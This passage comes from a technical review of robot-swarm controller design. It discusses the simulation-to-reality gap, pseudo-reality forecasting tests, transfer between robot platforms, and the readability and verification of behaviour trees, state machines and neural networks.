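| RMA | 50% | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| HIM | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| IDEA | 100% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

When the network chose "20 cm ahead", the robot moved 19.4 cm on average with IDEA, and only 13 to 15 cm with the other methods. Liu and colleagues also derived a limit on how much such errors can cost:

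|*V*(real) − *V*(simulation)| ≤ γ*L*ε/(1 − γ)

Here *V* is the expected total reward, and γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average distance between where an action takes the robots in simulation and in reality is at most ε, and *L* measures how strongly the expected reward depends on position. With γ = 0.99, the error from one step is multiplied by up to 99. Reducing the error from 6.6 cm to 0.6 cm, as in the example of the 20 cm action, divides the limit by 11.

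Near an obstacle, a difference of one centimetre can determine whether a robot crashes, so *L* is very large and the formula's limit may be too loose to be useful.

IDEA restricts what a network can do, much as modules do, so its success fits the view that coarse control transfers better. But the feedback controller may explain most of this success, because it makes each action have nearly the same effect in simulation and in reality. The robots also waited for each other before every step, with one of them giving the signal, and they got their positions from a motion-capture system. Waiting slowed down the two robots, and it would probably slow down a swarm of twenty even more.

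### Stopping early and avoiding doubtful controllers

An automatic search for a controller usually finds broadly useful behaviour first and refines it later. If the refinements mostly exploit the simulator, performance on real robots can peak and then decline while the simulated score still rises. Early stopping ends the search before that decline. According to Hasselmann and colleagues, earlier results suggest that early stopping could make neuroevolution more robust, but nobody has yet turned it into a reliable method. Designers cannot tell from the simulated score when to stop, so they would need a separate test, such as a run in pseudo-reality.

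Another approach is to learn which controllers the simulator scores accurately. Hasselmann and colleagues describe a method by Koos and colleagues that occasionally runs a candidate on a real robot during the search and records the difference between its real and simulated scores. The method uses these records to build a model that estimates the difference for new candidates. The search then keeps to controllers whose simulated scores are likely to be accurate.

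This deals with the problem directly, but part of the search must then run on real robots. Each real test would occupy the whole swarm, and Fiorella has no robots to spare while she drives to a customer. As of 2021, Hasselmann and colleagues knew of no one who had applied the method to a swarm.

### Fitting the simulator to the robots

An obvious response to an inaccurate simulator is to correct it. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight small robots costing about $80 each. The controllers had the same four-number form as the gathering rule of Gauci and colleagues.

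The team measured the robots and, wherever they differed from the simulator, changed the simulator or the hardware, whichever was easier. The original infrared sensor missed half of the robots at 25 cm, so they replaced it with a laser sensor that works up to 2 m. They fitted bumpers to keep the wheels from jamming in collisions. The robots could drive at 20 cm per second but detected one another reliably only at speeds up to 9 cm per second, so the simulator used that speed as its maximum. To set the simulator's friction, they made real robots collide and adjusted it until the simulated collisions looked the same.

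They then searched for controllers that produced a recognisable group behaviour and tried these on the robots. Of 30 controllers from the fitted simulator, about 70% produced the same behaviour on the first attempt and 90% within three attempts. Of 18 controllers from the default simulator, 22% did so on the first attempt and 27% within three.

The default simulator also produced two behaviours that never worked on the robots. In one, the robots slid along the walls. In the other, they circled the middle of the group while slipping past one another. Both behaviours depended on collisions without friction, a weakness that Hasselmann and colleagues also suspected in their own simulator.

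This is good evidence that fitting helps, but people judged by eye whether the behaviour was the same, and the study did not compare scores. A swarm can form the right shape and still take twice as long as the simulation predicted.

Hasselmann and colleagues have a more basic objection to correcting a simulator after a failure. A correction based on particular controllers and missions may not help with others, and it requires a person to watch real robots, which automatic design is meant to avoid. The objection is weaker if engineers measure a type of robot once, before anyone specifies a mission. They could then treat the fitted simulator as part of the method, as they treat AutoMoDe's modules.

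Software can also learn the correction. In *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, Mednikov and Gal (2026) started with a fast simulator that treats each drone as a point. They flew one drone at a time in a much more accurate simulator and trained five small networks to predict the error in the fast simulator's acceleration. They then trained a controller for the whole team in the fast simulator, using the average of the five predictions to correct it.

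They tested this on four tasks with teams of 3 to 18 drones. The resulting controllers beat those from the uncorrected simulator in all 24 combinations of task and team size. They also beat controllers trained from scratch in the accurate simulator in 22 of the 24, and took much less computing time. However, these tests used the accurate simulator in place of reality, and tests with real drones are still to come. The correction also leaves out the forces between drones, such as the downward wind from a drone overhead, because it comes from drones flying alone.

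### Making the simulator harsher than reality

Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulate Less, Expect More*, took almost the opposite approach. They kept the simulator very simple and deliberately made the simulated robots worse than the real ones. If a behaviour appears even under these conditions, the real robots should be able to produce it. They hope that *B*(real) ≥ *B*(simulation), where *B* is the probability that the behaviour appears.

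One team's robots had to form a rotating circle by turning left when they detected another robot and right when they did not. The team first measured several of the robots, and three that were set to drive at 25 mm per second averaged between 21.5 and 22.3 mm per second. Speeds varied more in the simulator than in these measurements, and the simulated sensors covered a smaller area than the real ones.

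They then simulated nine robots at many combinations of speed and turning rate, and charted which ones produced a circle. The middle of the successful region was a speed of 0.15 m per second and a turning rate of 0.75 radians per second. Nine real robots formed a circle with these settings on the first attempt.

The real swarm behaved as predicted in five of nine tests across the chart. That is a low success rate for a forecast, but all four errors were on the safe side, because the real robots formed a circle more easily than the simulated ones. Simulation had also spared the team fruitless experiments with two other types of robot, whose simulated versions never formed a circle.

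An earlier study from the same group, *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024), also reports that only five of nine physical tests matched the simulator. It presents the charts as a guide to choosing experiments, not as a substitute for them. The group got six robots of a different type to form the circle within the first few attempts, and eight robots spread out evenly using another rule.

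The method's weak point is its assumption that worse robots make a worse swarm. Noise can help a swarm, for example when slipping frees e-pucks that are stuck back to back. A simulator with exaggerated noise could therefore hide a deadlock that more precise robots would run into. Nine tests of one behaviour are too few to tell how often this happens, so an approver could not treat success in such a simulator as a guarantee of success on real robots.

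### From one type of robot to another

A controller may also have to move from one type of real robot to another. Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues studied this in a 2023 paper that shares its main title with the manifesto, *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*. They used two wheeled robots, the e-puck and the Mercator, which is about three times as large. The two have equivalent sensors, and the Mercator's speed and sensor range are larger in roughly the same proportion as its body. They scaled the arenas to match.

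Chocolate and EvoStick each designed ten controllers for each of three missions (gathering, foraging and exploring a grid) on each of two types of robot. Each of the 120 controllers ran once in simulation and once on a swarm of three real robots. Chocolate's controllers worked satisfactorily on both types, but EvoStick's usually failed to reproduce their simulated behaviour on either. This extends the 2021 result to a second type of robot, although three robots get in one another's way much less than twenty do.

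Unexpectedly, EvoStick did better on real Mercators than on real e-pucks, although its developers created it for the e-puck. The size of the reality gap therefore depends on the robot as well as on the design method.

The team then swapped the controllers, running those designed for e-pucks on Mercators and the reverse. Even in simulation, this caused a rank inversion. EvoStick's controllers outperformed Chocolate's on the robot they were designed for, but Chocolate's did better after the swap. On the real robots, both methods lost performance after the swap, but Chocolate's controllers transferred better. The best results came from running the design method again for the new robot. The journal version, *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* (Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues, 2024), reached the same conclusion.

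Kegeleirs and Birattari built on this work to argue that the reality gap is part of a wider "deployment gap", in which a controller that works in a simulator or on one robot may fail on any other platform. This matters because most swarm research uses small, cheap robots that would not be used in a warehouse or a disaster area. Kegeleirs and Birattari want researchers to routinely show that their swarms' controllers can transfer to other platforms. They also suggest using a small robot as a stand-in for a more capable one, provided that controllers have been shown to transfer between the two.

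The gap between simulation and real robots can be small. *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (October 2026) reports that one controller flew both 29-gram Crazyflies and larger, custom-built outdoor drones without retraining, including in woodland without GPS. In simulation, groups of 10 to 100 drones succeeded in 96% to 100% of tasks that involved crossing an area with obstacles.

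If the manufacturer of an armed swarm changes a motor, a sensor or the airframe, the approved controller may behave differently on the new hardware. Running the design method again would probably give better performance, but whoever approves the swarm would then have a new controller that the earlier tests do not cover.

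## Predicting real performance before deployment

Trials with real robots are the most reliable way to find out how much performance a controller will lose outside the simulator, but they are slow and expensive. If simulation could forecast the loss, a designer would need fewer of them. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap itself from the performance gap, which belongs to a particular controller:

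*G* = |*J*(simulation) − *J*(reality)|

Here *J* is the controller's expected score. The performance gap can be small for one controller and large for another, even with the same simulator, so each controller needs its own forecast.

### The pseudo-reality test

Ligot and Birattari developed a test that uses a second simulation model, called a pseudo-reality, in place of the real world. It has four steps:

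1. A design method produces a controller on one simulation model, the design model. Nobody changes the controller after that.
2. The tester runs the controller on the design model and records the score.
3. The tester runs it again, from the same starting positions, on a pseudo-reality. A more thorough version uses many pseudo-realities drawn at random from a range, and takes the median score.
4. The tester compares the two scores. A sharp fall is a warning that the controller depends on details of the design model. The second score serves as the forecast for real robots.

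In an invented example, one homing controller brings 18 robots to the patch on the design model but only 7 in pseudo-reality, which is a different simulator. Another brings 16 on the design model and 15 in pseudo-reality, so a designer using the pseudo-reality test would choose it despite its slightly lower score on the design model. As Kegeleirs and Birattari summarise the reasoning, a controller that copes with a change of simulator is more likely to cope with the change to real robots.

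The test doesn't need robots or a person, so a computer could run it while Fiorella drives to her customer. Even 50 extra runs add almost nothing to the 200,000 that a design method typically uses.

The second model can be very simple. Those in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* are all versions of the ARGoS simulator that differ only in five noise settings:

| Source of noise | Design model | Fixed pseudo-reality | Range for random pseudo-realities |
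|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speeds | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Obstacle sensors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Light sensors | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 to 1.50 |
| Floor sensors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Probability of failing to locate a neighbour | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

Light readings run from 0 to 1, so an error of up to 0.90 makes the light sensors nearly useless. The fixed pseudo-reality does not closely match a real e-puck.

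### Reproducing the reality gap without robots

Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, used simulation alone to reproduce both the drop in performance and the rank inversion between EvoStick and Vanilla seen in the first test of AutoMoDe. They adjusted the noise in a second simulation model by trial and error until controllers designed on the first model showed both effects when run on the second.

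Ligot and Birattari had picked the second model because it gave the right result, so it might have been a special case. In a 2020 follow-up, *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, they therefore also tested controllers on models drawn at random from around the design model, and got the same results.

The controllers must have fitted the particular model on which the search designed them. Both models are the same program with different noise settings, so the usual explanation for the reality gap, that the world is more complex than the simulator, cannot account for these results. Ligot therefore describes the gap as a generalisation problem, in line with the bias-variance argument.

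Most of the random models have noisier wheels and light sensors than the design model, and noise can lower any swarm's score. But noise that hurt every controller equally would not reverse their ranking. The ranking reverses only if the controller that was ahead depends more on the conditions of the design model, which is what overfitting means here.

Similar evidence comes from outside IRIDIA, in an experiment with a single robot. Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, trained a robotic fish in simulation to lead a guppy to a series of goals. They trained a separate controller on each of four models of guppy behavior. Every controller did best with the model it had trained on and markedly worse with the other three. Changing the random seed used in training made little difference compared with changing the model.

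### The test on 1,021 controllers

The 2018 and 2020 experiments showed that a pseudo-reality can reproduce known results, but not that it can predict new ones. For *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 missions. All the controllers had run on real e-pucks, and all the design methods had used the same ARGoS model.

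The study judged each forecast in three ways. If *p* is the predicted score and *r* the real one, the error is

error = ((*p* − *r*)/*r*)²

The second measure applies to a pair of controllers. It is 1 if the controller with the higher forecast also has the higher real score, and 0 otherwise. The third, regret, is the share of the better controller's real score that someone loses by following the forecast:

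regret = (*r*(better) − *r*(chosen))/*r*(better)

Suppose simulation predicts a score of 60 for a neural network and 40 for a modular controller, but on real robots the network scores 10 and the modular controller scores 30. The prediction error is (50/10)² = 25 for the network and (10/30)² = 0.11 for the modular controller. Someone who relied on the predictions would choose the network, which counts as a wrong choice with a regret of (30 − 10)/30 = 0.67.

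| Source of the forecast | Median error | Correct choices | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design model | 1.0 | 47% | 0.26 |
| One random pseudo-reality | 0.41 | 51% | 0.24 |
| Fixed pseudo-reality | 0.26 | 54% | 0.22 |

Both kinds of pseudo-reality did significantly better than the design model on all three measures. The error is squared, so a value of 0.26 means the forecast is off by about half the real score, and a value of 1.0 usually means it is twice the real score. Taking the median of several random pseudo-realities also helped. The median error fell to about 0.3 with 50 of them, but using hundreds did not reduce it further.

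### Forecast error by design method

The overall figures conceal a very large difference between design methods. The table gives the median error for each:

| Source of the forecast | Neural networks | Modular controllers | Human designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design model | About 26 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| One random pseudo-reality | 1.58 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Fixed pseudo-reality | 1 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

An error of 26 means that the design model predicted about six times the score the real robots achieved. The typical forecast was off by about a third for modular controllers and by slightly less for human designs. Ordinary simulation therefore gives a usable estimate for these two groups, and a pseudo-reality hardly improves it.

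For neural networks, the best pseudo-reality reduced the error from 26 to 1. The formula penalizes low forecasts only lightly, and predicting a score of zero for every controller would also give an error of exactly 1. By this measure, the best pseudo-reality was therefore no more accurate for networks than assuming that they would all fail completely. Its predictions are more useful as a warning of poor performance than as estimates of the score.

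The figure of 26 is also not independent of the comparison in which Hasselmann and colleagues found that evolved networks transfer badly. That comparison was one of the seven studies and produced 450 networks, probably most of the roughly 500 in the data. The human group is narrow too, consisting of the random walk, which loses hardly any performance on real robots, and designs by the five experts from the 2014 experiment.

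### Choosing the better of two controllers

A designer who has several candidates may need only their ranking, but simulation predicted rankings poorly. Ligot and Birattari compared 43,520 pairs of controllers, each pair from the same study. Choosing by the design model was right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and choosing by the fixed pseudo-reality was right 54% of the time. When the choice was wrong, the chosen controller scored on average about half as much as the better one.

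The pseudo-reality helped when the two controllers came from different families, such as a network and a state machine. It then predicted the better one in 67% of pairs, against 51% for the design model. Much of this advantage may reflect the tendency of networks to lose more performance. A useful comparison would have been a rule of always preferring the modular or human design, which requires no simulation.

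Within a family, each of the three forecasts was right in only 45% or 46% of pairs, so they would not have helped a designer choose between two modular controllers. However, most of the controllers had run only once on the real robots, so a lucky run could make the worse of two controllers look better. Even a perfect simulator would therefore get many close pairs wrong. The way the study counted ties may also have lowered the figures, because two swarms can easily finish with the same number of robots on a patch.

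### Why designing on the pseudo-reality does not help

If the fixed pseudo-reality gives better forecasts, designing controllers on it might also help. Ligot and Birattari tried this with Chocolate and EvoStick on two missions, gathering and foraging. Each method designed 20 controllers per mission, half on the usual model and half on the pseudo-reality. All 80 then ran on 20 real e-pucks.

Chocolate's controllers lost 29% of their simulated score if designed on the usual model and 25% if designed on the pseudo-reality. EvoStick's lost 81% and 86%, respectively. Both differences are small relative to the spread of the results, so the pseudo-reality is no closer to the real world than the usual model. It gives better forecasts because it differs from the model that the search has already exploited.

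A pseudo-reality is useful only if the search has no access to it. Ligot and Birattari suggest using such forecasts to stop a search early or to discard fragile candidates. This could save many robot trials, but the search would then select controllers that do well on the pseudo-reality and could overfit to it too. The final check would need another model that was not used in the design.

They changed only the noise, so the accuracy of a simulator may still matter in other ways. In the guppy experiment, accuracy made a large difference. Hocke and colleagues measured the distance between the numbers of goals reached in simulation and with live fish. It was 51 for the crudest fish model and 8 for a neural network trained on recordings of real guppies.

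### The Kilobot test

The 2022 study used only e-puck robots, and all its forecasts came from versions of one simulator. *Comparing simulation and physical kilobots performance in two ant-inspired foraging behaviours* (Ellis, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) used Kilobots and the CoppeliaSim simulator to test whether simulation would rank two handwritten strategies correctly.

In tandem running, a leader travels to the food along a line of stationary robots that act as beacons, and a second robot follows the leader. A lone scout has no beacons. It turns in a random direction, drives straight for a few seconds and repeats this until it finds the food. The table gives the median time in seconds that the follower or the scout took to reach the food.

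| Arena length | Tandem, real | Scout, real | Tandem, simulated | Scout, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.5 cm | 41.6 | 42.1 | 158.2 | 111.7 |
| 30.5 cm | 72.5 | 77.0 | 268.0 | 165.6 |
| 35.5 cm | 120.3 | 156.6 | 317.1 | 259.0 |

In all three arenas, tandem running was faster than lone scouting on the real robots but slower in simulation. Simulation also underestimated real performance, with searches taking 1.7 to 3.8 times as long as in reality. Forecasts are more often too high, but Kraus and Kuckling also found that real robots did better than simulated ones in one mission, controlled speed.

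The evidence for a rank inversion is weak. With five tandem runs and fifteen scout runs, none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Ellis and colleagues then combined the runs in pairs to include the time a leader needs to discover the food, which produced 3,003 combinations for each arena. Most of the differences became significant, but recombining the same few runs adds no new observations.

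The simulated and real robots also ran slightly different programs. Real scouts turned for 2.5 seconds at a time, because the team had found in pilot trials that 5-second turns did not produce a random search. Simulated scouts turned for 5 seconds, because with shorter turns they more often got stuck in a corner and toppled over. *Pogosim* (2025), a simulator for small robots called Pogobots, avoids this problem by running the same controller code as the robots.

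No search algorithm tuned either strategy, so the overfitting seen in evolved networks probably does not explain the reversal. Ellis and colleagues mainly suspect the simulated physics. Real Kilobots have bent legs and uneven motors, and they catch on small bumps in the floor. The team warns that a pseudo-reality might miss such effects. This is a fair criticism of pseudo-realities that vary only the noise, which also leave out the friction that makes e-pucks stick to walls. Ligot and Birattari propose changing the structure of the simulation in future versions. Only one or two Kilobots moved at a time, so the test does not show how much crowding would add to the problem.

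### Rare failures

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) addresses the problem of estimating the average score from a few costly real trials. But even an accurate forecast of the average can hide bad runs, as in the gathering trials with 40 e-pucks. A homing controller that always brings 16 of 20 robots to the patch has the same average as one that brings all 20 in eight runs out of ten and none in the other two. Ellis and colleagues mention that three tandem pairs failed in a separate set of eight trials with real Kilobots, and the median times above do not show this risk.

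Rare failures take many runs to detect. To show with 95% confidence that a swarm fails in less than 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs in a row without a failure. Simulation can easily provide that many, but it can reveal only failures the simulator can reproduce. For example, if neither the design model nor the pseudo-reality includes radio jamming, a drone swarm that leaves its assigned area when jammed will pass the tests in both.

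## Reading and checking the controller

Besides testing a controller in simulation, an inspector can read it or analyse it with software that does not run a swarm. How much the inspector can learn this way depends on the controller's form.

### One gathering controller in two forms

Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees as a control architecture*, tested Maple on a mission in which 20 e-pucks must gather on one of two black areas. Each area is 60 cm across, and the gap between them is 40 cm. The controller below is invented, but it uses only modules that Maple shares with Chocolate. As a state machine, it has two states:

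| State | Behaviour | Condition for leaving | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Exploration | Black floor | Waiting |
| Waiting | Stop | Few neighbours | Searching |

Each robot explores until the floor is black, stands still until few robots are nearby, and then starts exploring again. The condition "few robots are nearby" is the inverted neighbour count. When its two settings, threshold and steepness, are 4 and 3, a robot with two neighbours starts exploring again almost at once. On average, a robot with six neighbours waits about 40 seconds, and one with eight waits more than four hours.

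The same controller as a behaviour tree, in the layout that Maple uses, is:

- Sequence with memory
  - Selector
    - Condition: black floor
    - Behaviour: exploration
  - Selector
    - Condition: few neighbours
    - Behaviour: stop

At every control step, the program works through the tree from the root, and each part returns success, failure or "running". A selector moves on to its next item only if the previous one fails, and a sequence moves on only if the previous one succeeds. The memory makes the sequence resume at the branch that was running. Maple's behaviours always return "running", because the e-puck cannot detect when exploring or standing still is complete.

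Under this tree, a robot first checks whether the floor is black and explores until it is. It then checks whether few robots are nearby, stands still until that is true, and begins again. A reader has to know that each condition ends the behaviour beside it, although the layout could suggest that the condition starts it.

### A state that the robot cannot leave

Suppose someone changes the condition for leaving the waiting state from "few neighbours" to "white floor". The state still has an exit, so the machine satisfies Chocolate's rules. But a waiting robot stands on black floor, and unless another robot pushes it off, it will stay there for the rest of the run. To find this fault, an inspector has to check what the robot must sense to leave each state, and whether it can sense that while in the state.

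A similar fault in the tree is harder to spot. If the two items in the upper selector change places, the robot explores until the run ends, because exploration always returns "running" and the selector never reaches the condition. A reader could miss this because the new order, "explore, black floor", sounds as natural as the old one. Ligot and colleagues saw this fault when they let the search put conditions and behaviours in any order. In a foraging mission, many of the resulting trees got stuck in exploration and scored about as badly as robots moving at random.

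A fault can also lie in the settings. With a threshold of 0 and a steepness of 20, both of which Maple allows, a waiting robot with a single neighbour has about a two-in-a-billion chance of leaving at each step. It would wait a year and a half on average, but the diagram and the sentence read aloud would be the same as for the working controller.

### What software can check

| Form | What a reader can do | What software can check |
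|---|---|---|
| Weight table | Calculate the wheel speeds for given readings | The worst case for one step, if there is no hidden layer |
| State machine | Follow every exit from every state | Every combination of state and condition |
| Behaviour tree | Read the branches in order | Which branches can never run |
| Program code | Read named functions and search for commands | Programming errors and forbidden commands, but not always whether a line can run |

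A Chocolate state machine has at most four states, and its conditions depend only on the floor colour (three values) and the number of neighbours (0 to 19), so there are at most 4 × 3 × 20 = 240 cases. Software can list the possible next states and their probabilities for each case. It would find the year-and-a-half wait immediately. To find the white-floor fault, it would also need the rule that a stationary robot stays on the same colour.

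A neural network with 24 sensor readings has too many possible inputs to check exhaustively in this way. Even with only ten levels per reading there are 10²⁴ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 30 million years. If the network has no hidden layer, an inspector can instead add up the effects of the readings one by one. In the earlier example, an obstacle made the right wheel's sum exceed the left's by 3. One other sensor, with weights of 4 for the left wheel and −1 for the right, could favour the left wheel by up to 5 and so turn the robot towards the obstacle. This method does not work for a network with a hidden layer.

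Software can also confirm that a controller never issues a certain command, or issues it only after a certain condition is met. For an armed drone, it could check that no path through the controller releases a weapon without an operator's authorisation. The check would not cover a radio fault that made the drone register an authorisation nobody had given.

A controller can be faulty even if every part of it is reachable. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) describes a behavior tree with two conditions in the wrong order, for a robot that must deliver a cube. The robot drives to the delivery point, sets off to fetch the cube, and turns back as soon as it moves because it is no longer at the delivery point. It repeats this indefinitely. To detect such a loop, software needs a model of how each action changes the robot's situation.

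### Whether trees make better controllers

Any branch of a behaviour tree is itself a valid tree, so a designer or a search algorithm can move or delete it without breaking the rest. Ligot and colleagues tested whether this helps in a swarm by keeping Chocolate's modules and search algorithm and replacing its state machine with a behaviour tree.

The first missions tested were foraging and two-area gathering, with 50,000 simulated runs per design. Maple and Chocolate performed about as well as each other, both in simulation and on real robots. Both lost less performance than EvoStick when transferred from simulation to the robots. The modules therefore seem to matter more for the reality gap than the structure that connects them. None of the three methods got the real robots to agree on one black area.

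Ligot and colleagues then varied the number of simulated runs from 500 to 200,000. With 5,000 runs, Maple beat Chocolate at both missions. Maple has far fewer combinations of modules to search, 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) against Chocolate's 6²⁰. With 200,000 runs, Chocolate was better at foraging, because its robots left the nest directly and searched only the grey floor. Maple's trees can't express this strategy, since only one condition can end each behaviour, while a state in Chocolate can have four exits.

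Finally, they tried five other tree layouts in simulation, and none beat Maple at both missions. The one that did better at gathering relied on robots standing still whenever no behaviour is running. Most of its trees had no "stop" module, so a reader would not find a part that holds the robots on the black area. Ligot and colleagues conclude that trees are better than state machines only when few simulated runs are available. They blame the modules, which cannot report success or failure and so leave many of a tree's features unused.

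### Evolved trees and how people simplified them

In *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018) evolved behaviour trees of any shape for 25 Kilobots that foraged for imaginary food. The robots' small memory limited a tree to about 140 nodes, and trees that used more than three-quarters of the available space lost points. The best tree had 24 nodes. Jones and colleagues shortened it to 18 by hand, partly by removing a test of whether a number was at least as large as itself.

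Jones and colleagues read the controller as three rules. The robot drives forward until it reaches food, then alternates left turns and forward movement until it is out of the food area. If that fails, it turns left some more. One part of the last rule runs only if the distance to the nest shrinks by 59 mm within half a second. They concluded that this part never runs, since a Kilobot cannot travel that far in half a second.

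This reading appears to be wrong. The robot estimates its distance to the nest from its neighbours' messages rather than measuring it. Away from the nest, the estimate is 500 mm if no messages arrive, and the controller averages the estimate over five steps. A first message that put the distance at 150 mm would lower the average by 70 mm in one step, enough to trigger the extra turn. The consequence is minor, but it shows that even a system's designers can misread a tree of 18 nodes if they mistake a change in a sensor estimate for the robot's movement.

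In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (Jones, Winfield and colleagues, 2019), the trees evolved on the robots themselves, nine modified e-pucks that had to push a frisbee across an arena. Software reduced one successful tree from 134 nodes to nine by applying rules that leave the behaviour unchanged, such as deleting everything in a sequence after an item that always fails. To check for mistakes, the team ran the original and reduced trees in simulation for 60 seconds and compared every position, sensor reading and motor command.

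The nine nodes contain two behaviours besides collision avoidance. If the frisbee is not straight ahead, the robot drives in an anticlockwise arc until its camera detects the frisbee, then turns towards it. This behaviour is easy to follow. If the frisbee is straight ahead, the robot gets its direction from a formula that combines the camera, compass and obstacle sensors, with factors such as −20.7 and 6.5. The formula's meaning was not immediately clear even to the researchers, who had to work out which terms were large enough to matter. A tree with a readable structure can therefore contain a formula as hard to interpret as a small neural network.

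Their analysis did help them improve the controller. They found that a lone robot could not push the frisbee reliably, and adjusted four numbers by hand to correct this. In simulation, the lone robot's score rose from 0.039 to 0.12 and the swarm's from 0.27 to 0.30. An automatic search over the same four numbers might have found a similar improvement, so reading the tree may not have been necessary.

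### Whether anyone has tested readability on people

In both studies, the people who read the trees had also built the system that produced them. Other researchers treat readability as a property of the tree format. Montague, Hart and Paechter, in *A Hierarchical Approach to Evolving Behaviour-Trees for Swarm Control*, write that people can easily interpret trees, and Hogg, Harvey and colleagues, in *Evolving Behaviour Trees for Supervisory Control of Robot Swarms*, call their evolved strategies human-readable. Hunt (2026), in *Temperament Engineering*, argues that an operator could predict the general character of a robot's behaviour from a setting such as "boldness = 0.2", but does not report a test with operators.

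Iovino and colleagues counted the boxes and arrows in a diagram of each controller. For *M* actions, a tree has about 7*M* − 1 of them. A state machine that can recover from errors has about 5*M* + 4, plus *M* − 1 for each state that must be reachable from all the others. With ten actions, that is 69 for the tree and 54 for the state machine, or 72 if two states must be reachable from everywhere. They acknowledge that readability is subjective. They also expect operators to need more training for trees, because the type they studied starts again from the root at every step and can interrupt any action. A state machine shows directly what may come next.

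For *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems*, Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 practitioners from industry and universities, after one of the researchers had spent three months introducing behavior trees to a team at an automotive company. The practitioners reported that trees made the robots' decisions clearer and helped teams communicate, including with non-technical colleagues. They had mixed opinions on whether trees remain manageable as they grow. These reports are useful evidence about working with trees, but people can feel that they understand a diagram and still predict the robot's next action wrongly.

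*Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to a test of understanding, although it concerns a single robot. The researchers cite their earlier finding that people without a technical background could not understand state machines, but participants in that experiment saw only an icon for the robot's current state, never the whole machine. In the 2021 study, programming a simulated robot through a visual interface improved people's knowledge of its controller. People who knew more were significantly better at achieving the goal of the interaction.

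Non-experts may struggle to read the tree itself, so *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents software that answers questions of the form "Why A and not B?". The software builds a model of cause and effect from the tree and searches it for changes that would have led to B. In one example, a robot ends a memory exercise because the user's frustration is 0.8, and would have repeated the sequence if it had been 0.7 or below. For the gathering controller, an answer might be that a robot left the black area because it had two neighbours, and would probably have stayed if it had had six.

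Love and colleagues showed on simulated trees that the answers were correct, but correct answers may still confuse people. They cite a user study by other researchers in which people found explanations from a language model less understandable and less trustworthy than those built from templates.

No study appears to have given people the same swarm controller in several forms and measured how well they could predict its behaviour or find a planted fault. The claim that swarm controllers are "human-readable" is therefore plausible but untested.

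### Recovering rules from a swarm

If a controller is unreadable or unavailable, an observer can try to infer readable rules from the swarm's movements. *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors* (Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert, 2022) describes the swarm by eight measures, such as its centre, its spread and the average distance between nearest neighbours. An evolutionary search then looks for a behaviour tree that produces similar values for these measures in a simulated swarm.

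They tested this on 100 simulated swarms whose trees combined three of nine possible behaviours, and recovered 75 of the trees exactly. The number fell to 70 with four behaviours, 57 with five and 43 with six. Random motion was the hardest to identify. The search missed it in 22 of 37 cases, and in 18 of these found collision avoidance instead. The two can look similar when combined with a behaviour that pulls robots together.

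The task was easier than it would be with an unknown swarm, because the correct behaviours were always among the nine options and the same simulator produced both the original and the imitation. There are only 165 ways to choose three behaviours from nine if order does not matter and repeats are allowed. The search evaluated 50 trees in each of 30 generations, so it could have tried every combination.

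When a swarm is matched by numerical measures, the inferred rules can also depend on how the values are compared. Fialho Jesus and Kuckling (2026), in *How Swarms Differ*, applied the same eight measures to six known behaviours. With one common method of comparison, gathering and spreading out were more similar (0.86) than two kinds of flocking (0.83). Another method clearly separated flocking from gathering. The problem does not always arise, since Alharthi and colleagues always recovered gathering and spreading out in their three-behaviour test.

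A tree inferred from a swarm controlled by a neural network is also only a hypothesis about the network. It may match every observed run and still differ from the network in a situation nobody recorded. To get the benefits of a readable controller, an approver would have to replace the network with the tree and test the swarm again.

### From one robot's rules to the group

The main objection is that reading a controller explains only a single robot's behaviour. Jones and colleagues concede in their 2018 study that understanding an evolved tree does not make it possible to predict the swarm. For example, none of the nine nodes in the frisbee controller refers to cooperation, yet two robots can push steadily where one cannot, because each corrects the other's drift and collision avoidance keeps them apart. The researchers discovered by running simulations that the swarm's score grew more than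 proportionally with the number of robots, up to seven.

They reply that a controller people can understand is more likely to lead to insights about the group. *A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors* (2021) offers a more concrete way to connect the behavior of individual robots to that of the group. One model estimates the group's score from the situations the individual robots are in, and another gives the probabilities that a robot will pass from one situation to the next. Together, the models can estimate how changing one robot's rule would affect the group. However, the model that estimates the score is a neural network, so an inspector would have to test it instead of reading it.

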